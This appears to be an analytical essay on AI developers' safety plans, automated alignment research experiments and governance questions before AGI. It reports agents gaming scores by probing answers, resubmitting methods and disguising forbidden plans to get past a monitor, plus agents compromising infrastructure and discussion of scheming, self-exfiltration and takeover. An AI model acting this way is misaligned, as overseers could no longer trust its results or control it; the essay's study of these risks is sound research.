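Clymer also recommends that Magma begin by scaling its capabilities about as fast as it can. It may put some resources into safety, as long as this slows its progress by no more than about 5 per cent. Magma would continue this way until AI agents make AI software research roughly three times faster than it was with 2024 systems. Clymer admits that the advice sounds reckless.

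Clymer defends it by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of going faster at each stage. A faster Magma gets more capable AI labour, more convincing demonstrations of danger, safety research on more relevant systems, more money and computing power, and more influence over governments and the rest of the industry. Going faster also adds to the risk directly, puts pressure on competitors, makes Magma's warnings less credible and uses up resources that could have gone to safety. Clymer thinks these drawbacks are small at first, because early systems cannot cause an extreme catastrophe and rivals would not slow down even if Magma did. Later the drawbacks grow and the benefits shrink. For instance, additional capability no longer makes the demonstrations much more convincing, and a lack of safety measures limits how much reliable work the systems can do. He expects slowing down to become the better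 strategy at some point after the threefold speed-up.

Most of the benefits Clymer lists come from being ahead of other developers, or at least level with them. They are good reasons for Magma to stay near the frontier, as Bowman also advises, but weaker reasons to move the frontier forward. If several developers speed up for these reasons, none gains much on the others and all reach the dangerous period sooner. They would then have less time for the slow preparations that Clymer considers urgent.

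The plan also depends on Magma noticing when to change course, and then doing so. Clymer calls the threefold figure fairly arbitrary, and developers may find it hard to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's researchers used AI agents and how many experiments they ran, but it gives no overall figure for how much research had sped up, and it warns that overall progress would probably lag behind those measures. Promises to slow down later are not very reliable either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to certain red lines. One reader of Clymer's plan wanted a pause just before AI overtakes the top human experts, but did not know how anyone could bring it about.

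### What the plans leave to AI

In Bowman's Chapter 2, AI systems are about as capable as people and their actions are still mostly understandable. Automated researchers do much of the research on aligning systems far more capable than themselves, and people have to follow it well enough to judge how it is going. People also have to defend the models against the best-equipped states and test every significant improvement, since systems may by then recognise tests and influence the results. Bowman gives no checklist for Chapter 3, when AI is broadly superhuman, and hopes no tasks will remain by then. He thinks a developer that has not decisively solved the core problems by that point is unlikely to recover from a major error, so it would have failed even if nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

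Hobbhahn defines failure as either of two events. The first is that someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or the model copies itself out of the company. The second is that the first AI system to speed up alignment research substantially, perhaps tenfold, is scheming without anyone detecting or stopping it. If neither happens, he hopes such a system could do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and that people could use the results to align its successor. A commenter pointed out that he leaves governments out. A plan that included them would have people explaining misalignment to senior officials, preparing for emergencies and working out ways to verify regulation. The omission is deliberate, since Hobbhahn chose to assume that governments would not change much, but it makes the plan depend heavily on a few companies.

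Clymer is more specific about when to hand over the research. The AI agents must be at least as trustworthy as the human developers together with the institutions that hold them to account, and at least as capable in everything that matters for safety, including anticipating how their work will affect society. He allows for a period after the handover in which people might still discover it was a mistake and reverse it, and he defines failure as a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

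Handing over is only one of the ways Clymer's plan can end. He would prefer the leading developers to agree on a pause of more than about four months. If they will not agree and Magma is falling behind, he suggests that it should "self-destruct", which means slowing down alone and letting the others overtake it. This would free resources for safety and show that its warnings were sincere. One reader guessed that there was a 15 per cent chance that the major players would listen if the leading company shut down, and expected them to ignore a company that was already behind. Another replied that Magma should stay open and spend everything it had left on safety, which would be useful even if nobody followed its example.

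### What has happened since

Developers have now taken several of these steps. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close to the latest date that Clymer assumed and later than Hobbhahn's median. People still direct much of the work. Over six months, they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

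OpenAI has shown that a developer can pause. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. Bowman wanted developers to be ready to pause, though he had in mind a pause with no guaranteed end. The incident suggests that OpenAI's security still fell short of what Hobbhahn considered the minimum.

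Less has happened with independent oversight. Bowman wrote in 2024 that the most urgent safety problem Anthropic could not solve itself was the lack of respected outside organisations to rule on whether a system was safe. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still proposing a law that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the companies. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported both measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

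### How AI would take over alignment research

All three plans depend on automated alignment research, which is alignment research done largely by AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how it could proceed. People first build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and they confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents and human researchers then work together to align the next generation, and combine their evidence to estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which help align the generation after that.

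People hand over a little more of the work to each generation of AI agents. At first, people choose the research directions, set the measures of success and decide what the experiments prove. Later, the agents invent new lines of research and new measures, and start to assemble the safety assessments too. Human researchers then act more like a funding body, reading results and deciding who gets resources. The hope is that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that existing agents can align it.

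Joe Carlsmith argues in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that AI agents need not be superintelligent to solve alignment. If human researchers could have solved it by themselves given enough time, then AI systems that match the best of them could also solve it, since they would add more of the same labour. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, similarly argues in *Alignment is not solved* that developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They can also read and understand its work, because alignment research is their own field.

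Leike became more optimistic during 2025. Anthropic tests its models with automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. The company's models did much better in November than in May, and fairly simple changes to the training data seemed to be enough to produce the improvement, though he calls the audits very imperfect. His evidence on how much AI was speeding up the research comes from an informal poll around November 2025, in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If that trade left them equally productive, the tools were equivalent to about 11 to 33 per cent more staff, far less than the tenfold gains in the plans.

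### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 gave AI agents complete alignment research problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more intelligent than themselves. They scored each method by how much of the gap between teacher and student it recovered:

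score = (student trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent right, a properly taught student would get 80, and the actual student gets 75, the score is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Anthropic announced the result in April.

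The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent methods and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. For example, some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. The researchers tested two of the agents' legitimate ideas on new kinds of data. Both worked on mathematics, and one worked on code. They then tried one of the best ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, and found no improvement beyond the noise.

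The larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

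Each test score was the proportion of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. The researchers combined the scores for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero for a fault if at least one test showed no improvement. On a test hidden from the agents, the leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten faults. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

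For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers say this is not a direct comparison. The result shows that agents can search through many plausible methods cheaply, but not whether they have better ideas than people.

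Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues had earlier found that giving each agent a different direction helped a lot. Chen's agents started with a literature survey, which may have given them some of what a human idea would have added.

The test closest to what the plans require used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The gap in capability between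 the two models was small, as the staged approach assumes, but the audit covered only those ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, or 2.4 per cent. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In a few, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

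Both teams had people decide in advance what counted as success, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck. An experiment at Meta suggests that AI still needs help deciding this. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent build tests for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds. The table shows four models' scores on the best version. Lower scores mean a harder test. The last two rows are for a test of whether a model can tell if a reply to a peer reviewer answers the criticism.

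| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose the subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Without help, the agent built a test that models could already pass. One sentence of human direction barely changed most scores, while detailed direction roughly halved some of them. On a test of avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed direction lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4. Muse Spark both built the tests and judged whether they were sound, and only one run had no human direction. Li and colleagues expect people to be needed less as models improve. But the agents are currently much better at raising a score than at deciding what to measure, and the safety of the whole process depends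 on the latter.

### Work that people cannot easily judge

Some of the most important judgements in alignment research have no clear standard of success. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "fuzzy", and they worry most about those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example of a fuzzy task is deciding what an experiment implies about a system nobody has deployed yet. Researchers cannot put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important to see whether it betrays them, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and decide how much they can conclude from the results.

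Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Suppose that a misaligned system has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all five about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2 to the fifth power). If they all share the same blind spot, it passes all five once in five attempts. In that case, an assessment that treats the tests as independent would underestimate the system's chance of passing all five by a factor of about 600, even if each result was reported correctly. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share blind spots.

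Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system with great confidence, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the research. AI agents' mistakes may be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Agents will also make some errors that people rarely make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system that it is being tested. In most sciences, somebody eventually notices a mistake, as when experiments and a better theory forced physicists to give up the idea that light travels through an ether. In alignment, the developer may release the system before anyone notices the mistake.

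They see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on good judgement carrying over to tasks that people can't check, or they could break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. It is hard to know whether the training has carried over, because nobody can check the agents' work on the tasks that matter. Breaking a judgement into parts does not yet solve the problem of different pieces of evidence sharing the same flaws.

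Leike admits that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He thinks automated research can still achieve a lot without solving them, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several parts of alignment, and agents can make up for poor judgement by trying many things and repeating the most interesting results. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people can check many conceptual claims by experiment, although they still have to interpret the experiments. A commenter on Leike's essay replied that fuzzy judgement can't be separated out and inspected, because an agent writing ordinary code makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes.

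The 2026 experiments do not settle this disagreement, because the researchers deliberately chose problems they could score. Chen and colleagues cite the argument by Bowkis and colleagues and limit their claims to faults that developers already know how to measure. The results strengthen Leike's case for that part of alignment. They also weaken the idea that agents need to be trustworthy before they can be useful, since these agents sometimes cheated and still produced working methods. But the researchers could catch the cheating because they knew what a correct result looked like.

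The companies and their critics disagree about timing. OpenAI hopes that automated research could help solve alignment, and points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. It concedes, however, that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety will keep pace. Even allowing for what he calls the companies' "nebulous plans" to accelerate safety research with AI, Lifland does not think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He believes that very low risk would require many years of slowdown. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, rejects the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capability. Some forecasters have used that assumption to predict that most alignment work will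 happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

Lifland's "many years" is a judgement that the 2026 results neither confirm nor rule out. A developer may also be unable to tell who was right. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that using weaker AI to align stronger AI would probably leave people in an ambiguous position, having to either gamble on deploying a system or hold back one that was safe.

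### Can many AI researchers replace time?

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, examines the limits of this idea in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Doubling the number of factories can double the number of robots, but doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, because two teams can make the same one. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

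Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the usual economic models, so that progress depends on the amount of research effort available or the amount that people know how to use at once, whichever is smaller. He gives two reasons why AI research has this second limit. Experiments have steps that must run in order, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one shorter. A million researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next.

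The limit can rise as people invent better ways to coordinate agents. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard prediction of explosive progress is unchanged. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology advances, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not know which of these is true and says hardly anyone has studied the question. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, at least at first, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records.

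The 2026 experiments show early signs of the problem. When Wen and colleagues did not assign research directions, their nine agents soon converged on a few approaches. In Chen and colleagues' work, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. Scores still rose, but this repetition suggests that the thousandth agent would add much less than the fifth.

Even a small amount of waiting that AI cannot shorten would greatly reduce how much AI speeds up safety research. Clymer imagines AI making this research ten times faster for eight months, which would produce about six years' worth of progress. At that speed, AI would do 80 months of work in eight. If a tenth of that work were waiting, the waiting would take 8 months and the rest 7.2, so the job would take about 15 months instead of 8. If a quarter were waiting, it would take 26 months.

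AI can shorten some sequential work, however, by thinking faster. Soares talks of 25-year chunks of research partly because he believes some ideas need one person to think for years. An AI that thought 100 times faster than a person, the speed Clymer imagines for future systems, could do 25 years of pure thinking in three months. It could not speed up an experiment that has to run for a month. Automation would therefore ease Soares's worry most if what alignment still needs is a theory, although a theory is also the kind of result that people would find hardest to check.

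The same limits apply to capability research, Trammell's main subject. If the limits slow both kinds of research equally, alignment researchers get more calendar time but do not catch up. The limits may well slow alignment research more. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but harder faults may appear only when agents work for days, and each attempt to fix them would take correspondingly longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to find the group size at which adding agents stops helping. Running this test on both an alignment problem and a capability problem would show which kind of research benefits more from extra agents.

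### How prepared the companies are

The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies twice a year, and its July 2026 index rated preparations for existential safety as their weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai failed. Reviewers recognised some constructive attempts, including Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions for losing control of a system, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also questioned how much the industry relies on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. This criticism also applies to Hobbhahn's plan, since his main defence is to monitor what models write as they reason.

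Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, assigned the grades. They worked mostly from public documents, so a company that plans carefully but publishes little may score lower than it deserves. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Meta and Z.ai did answer and received the same grade, so not answering cannot explain all the failures. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it is not neutral, but its low marks agree with what OpenAI concedes about its own position. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) also described Ds and Fs for existential safety the previous December, when the institute said no company had a plan for safe superintelligence.

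Nobody appears to have published a reliable current estimate of how the industry divides its people or money between safety and capabilities. Anyone making one would have to decide how to count work that serves both, such as training a model to follow instructions. Counting people is also becoming less informative. By August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, so a count of its staff would miss about three-quarters of the hours. A company could employ many alignment researchers and still give nearly all of its agents and computing power to capability research.

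## Which governance questions must be settled before AGI arrives?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that some problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence can help, and that people will have lost the chance to deal with others by then. They therefore reject an argument some people make for leaving governance to aligned AI. According to that argument, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation useless, while an aligned one could tell people how to solve everything else. The company plans similarly concentrate on alignment and leave most later problems to aligned AI.

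### A century of progress in ten years

They begin their case with speed, asking readers to imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If technology speeds up tenfold but people don't, it is as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

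The prediction that AI could cause this depends on how fast research effort grows. The number of human researchers rises by about 4 per cent a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, more computing power and better algorithms were together making training about ten times more effective each year, and the computing power available to run finished models was growing 2.5-fold a year. If better training reduces the computing power needed to run models by the same factor, the amount of research AI can do grows 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate. AI does only a small share of research at first, but once it does as much as all human researchers, total research effort would grow at nearly the AI rate.

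Progress would grow more slowly than effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easier discoveries first. The two authors allow for both effects with a standard growth model:

rate of technological progress = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. To make progress ten times faster, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold (10 to the power of 1/0.75). It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of the usual 4, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. A century of progress in ten years therefore takes roughly 600 times as much research effort. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after matching the human level, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the model, that yields more than 300 years' worth of progress.

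The argument that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade is weakest on physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which still leaves a large margin. They also give a more pessimistic model, suggested by Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do at the same time. In that model, ten million times the effort yields growth of 19.6 per cent a year, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. A tenfold speed-up needs 15 per cent. They admit that the case is no longer clear on those assumptions, though they still consider a century in a decade more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. Even thirty years of progress in ten would strain institutions that take several years to pass a law.

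### What can wait for aligned superintelligence

Some preparation is a waste of time. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, the drug candidates people find today will matter only until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, apart from training a few experts.

Under one test, a problem can wait if it won't arise before superintelligence can help with it and the opportunity to deal with it won't close before then. The opportunity can close early because people are already setting a precedent that will be hard to change, because remedies such as treaties, institutions and human expertise take years to build, or because the parties will agree only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power.

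The table shows how they sort the main challenges.

| Challenge | Example | Why it may not wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems disempower people | Arises early |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones | Arises early |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or people stop listening to good advice | Arises early |
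| Concentration of power | One leader commands an automated army | Arises early, and the opportunity closes early |
| Value lock-in | A regime staffs itself with copies of the same loyal AI | Opportunity closes early |
| Competitive pressure | The countries that neglect safety grow fastest | Opportunity closes early |
| Digital minds | AI workers may have interests that matter morally | Opportunity closes early |
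| Space | One country takes most of the resources beyond Earth | Opportunity closes early |

They add the problem of sharing enormous new wealth, and they expect challenges that nobody has thought of yet.

Early work can also affect how much superintelligence helps governments. In 2025, civil servants in the United States and Britain who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models, even though the public could. If governments keep these restrictions on access, they may have to make their hardest decisions without the AI advice that was supposed to make waiting safe.

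### Concentration of power

Aligned AI can serve people who intend to seize power. Dictators have depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse an order or change sides. An automated army that reliably obeyed one person would remove that check. Progress in alignment could therefore make this danger worse unless somebody also decides whose orders the AI should follow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a human takeover to become possible before an AI takeover does. Someone who already runs a country or a large company has money, staff and authority, and might need only moderately capable AI to take full control, while a misaligned AI would have to start without those advantages. A superintelligence built after a human takeover could not restore the balance of power, because it would belong to the people who had taken control.

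Two countries racing to build superintelligence could both gain from agreeing to share the world's resources, but only while the outcome is uncertain, because the winner would no longer have any reason to share. Suppose one country has a 20 per cent chance of winning and its rival has an 80 per cent chance. They could agree in advance to split the resources 20 to 80, whoever wins. Each would get the same amount on average as from the race, but the first fifth of the world's resources is worth far more to a country than the last. If value rises with the square root of resources, for instance, the weaker country's guaranteed share is worth 0.45 to it and its gamble only 0.2, while the stronger country's share is worth 0.89 and its gamble 0.8.

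The bargain fails if both countries are overconfident. If each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 per cent of the resources, and no division can satisfy both. The countries need to agree early, but their agreement must also bind a winner that may be strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very difficult, and hope that AI will help.

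Other remedies are slow to build. Politicians and chief executives usually keep their jobs for years, so some of the people who will control superintelligence may already hold their positions. Governments are also now setting precedents on autonomous weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants courts, legislatures and senior human overseers to supervise such weapons, and wants a ban on using fully autonomous ones domestically. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's own. He says neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, but he has fewer proposals for restraining companies. Beyond safety regulation, he mainly points to the trust that oversees Anthropic and says the industry should go further.

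Developers have to settle some of these questions in their instructions to the models. If they tell an AI to obey both the United States Constitution and the President, they must also specify what it should do when the two conflict and how certain it must be before it refuses. Concentration of power meets every condition in the test, and no other challenge is a higher priority for early work.

### Digital minds

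A digital mind is an AI system whose experiences or interests may matter for their own sake. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so companies may build vast numbers of these systems without knowing whether they are mistreating any of them. Much of the difficulty is scientific and philosophical, so the question seems like a good one to leave to a superintelligence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want to start sooner because commercial habits are likely to form first. Customers will pay for assistants and companions that seem to have feelings. Developers have a motive to train AI systems to deny being sentient, or to say that they enjoy serving people, whether or not it is true. A superintelligence trained this way would be an unreliable source on the question that people had left for it to answer. An industry that depended on the labour of such systems would also resist any finding that they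 had rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to factory farming, in which breeders have produced chickens that reach market weight in about seven weeks and have no say in how they live.

Granting AI systems rights early could also go badly. If every AI system had a vote, the ones that copied themselves fastest would win elections. A right to own property might give AI systems an honest way to pursue their goals and less reason to deceive anyone, but it would also give them resources to use in a takeover. Concern for their welfare could rule out some methods of controlling them.

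For these reasons MacAskill and Moorhouse ask mainly for research into which rights would make sense. They also suggest that sentient systems should at least be able to say what they want, refuse a task for good reason and ask to leave their circumstances. A right to leave might have to include a ban on reloading any copy that had objected, because an owner can restore a deleted system from a saved copy.

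By their test, a theory of consciousness can largely wait, but the systems that companies sell in the meantime need rules before AGI arrives. The case for settling these rules early is weaker than the case for limiting power, because a later government could repeal a bad rule about digital minds, though it could not undo any suffering the rule had caused.

### Space

Space governance looks easier to put off, because large-scale asteroid mining is not close and missions to other stars would come later still, probably after superintelligence.

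Whoever first claims resources in space may keep them. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually far exceed industry on Earth. A country could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect, though they know of no standard analysis, that star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first division of them might be permanent.

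They argue for acting now because new space rules will set a precedent. In 2025, the last major space treaty had stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and they expected important new agreements by around 2027. They based that date mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants, which is thin evidence for a deadline. If the talks take longer, acting now is less urgent, but rules on asteroid mining will still set a precedent whenever countries agree on them.

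The proposed rules for space are largely a way to postpone decisions safely. Countries could agree that nobody may send a mission beyond the Solar System without broad international consent. Limits on claiming resources could be temporary, or could begin only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. People could then work out how to divide space later, with much better advice, and countries would only have to agree now that none of them may decide alone. Such a rule might not restrain a country that was far ahead of the rest, but it would at least make a violation obvious while other countries could still respond.

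### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how steady improvements in AI could cause this without a sudden jump in capability or a plot by AI systems.

One argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work, so they eventually collapse if they neglect people's basic needs. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

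In the United States, consumer spending has made up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of the economy for more than a century. Most consumers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work instead, the money goes elsewhere. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes AI still more necessary. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and the companies earning those profits can spend them on influencing politics and public opinion.

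Aligning each system does not prevent this, because every company's AI could do exactly what the company wanted and most people could still end up with no influence over the economy. Measured growth might be excellent throughout. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but direct a shrinking share of economic activity, and a harsher one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. On this account, people could lose their bargaining power even if they kept all their skills, which makes the problem different from Russell's worry that people who rely on machines will lose the ability to manage without them.

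Ownership or redistribution could keep people wealthy even if AI replaced their labour. Shareholders don't have to work to command resources, and a majority could vote to tax AI profits and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but doubt that it would keep people in charge, because a state that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to respect their rights. There is no historical test of this, since even the most brutal governments of the past depended on human labour.

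*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one, points out that both assume technological progress continues without interruption. If AI stalled before it could replace most workers, people would keep much of their leverage.

The deferral test is hard to apply here because the challenge doesn't arise on any particular date. Handing one more task to AI is a small and reversible step for a firm, but each such step leaves workers and voters slightly less able to reverse the others. That favours acting while employers and governments still need people. Amodei suggests investment accounts for everyone, or income support funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. These would protect incomes, but an income that depends on the government's goodwill gives people little power over the government. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and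 plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of power.

### What governments would have to prepare

Preparations also depend on who ends up directing AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out four possibilities and about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects that superintelligence would escape human control by default if it were built soon.

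Barnett and Scher prefer a future in which countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would have to learn how to monitor specialised chips, agree on what to restrict and write emergency plans. Whether to use the switch is a separate decision, though Barnett and Scher think the world eventually should.

In the US National Project scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. It would need a way to measure its lead, a safety plan, and a way to tell if the plan was failing. The Light-Touch scenario resembles the present, with private companies leading development under little regulation. Governments would still need to know what the companies were building, help them protect it from theft, and decide which capabilities were too dangerous to leave in private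 hands. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, countries hold back one another's projects by threatening to damage them. They would need to know how visible and vulnerable those projects were, and which attacks might start a war.

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
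| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and a reader who thinks alignment is easier would rate the risk of losing control lower in some scenarios. But no scenario gets a low rating for lock-in, the risk that harmful values or an authoritarian government become permanent. Even a successful halt would not settle who should hold power when development resumed.

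Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a national project in more detail but doesn't say whether there should be one. She announces four priorities but explains only three. She says the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay willing to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Under that plan, the project would have to use a decisive advantage without violence, respect rival countries' sovereignty, and avoid provoking an attack. She acknowledges that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

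Her seven safety features are:

1. Rapid reporting of dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, with protected channels for staff who disagree.
2. Clear thresholds for pausing, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can start.
3. A board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model.
4. Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the probability of catastrophe.
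5. A geopolitics division that tracks rivals and plans for military threats, stolen models and power grabs inside the project.
6. A programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements, possibly through controls built into chips.
7. Limits on what AI systems may do in research, and an agenda for using them to improve safety.

A government that took over AI development in a crisis would have trouble inventing all this at the same time. The board needs an act of Congress, and the verification programme needs years of engineering. Reporting channels are easier to create. In 1959 the United States set up CRITIC to carry urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. Within a year it had cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But staff also need to know what to report, and Hastings-Woodhouse found no law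 or company policy that specified both the exact capabilities and the tests for them.

The design protects people better against accidents than against the government that would run the project. Centralisation would end the race between American companies, but it would also put the most powerful AI under a single authority, the danger MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. A government able to take over a whole industry might also be able to replace a board that opposed it, and secrecy could keep the public from noticing.

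### Supposing that alignment is solved

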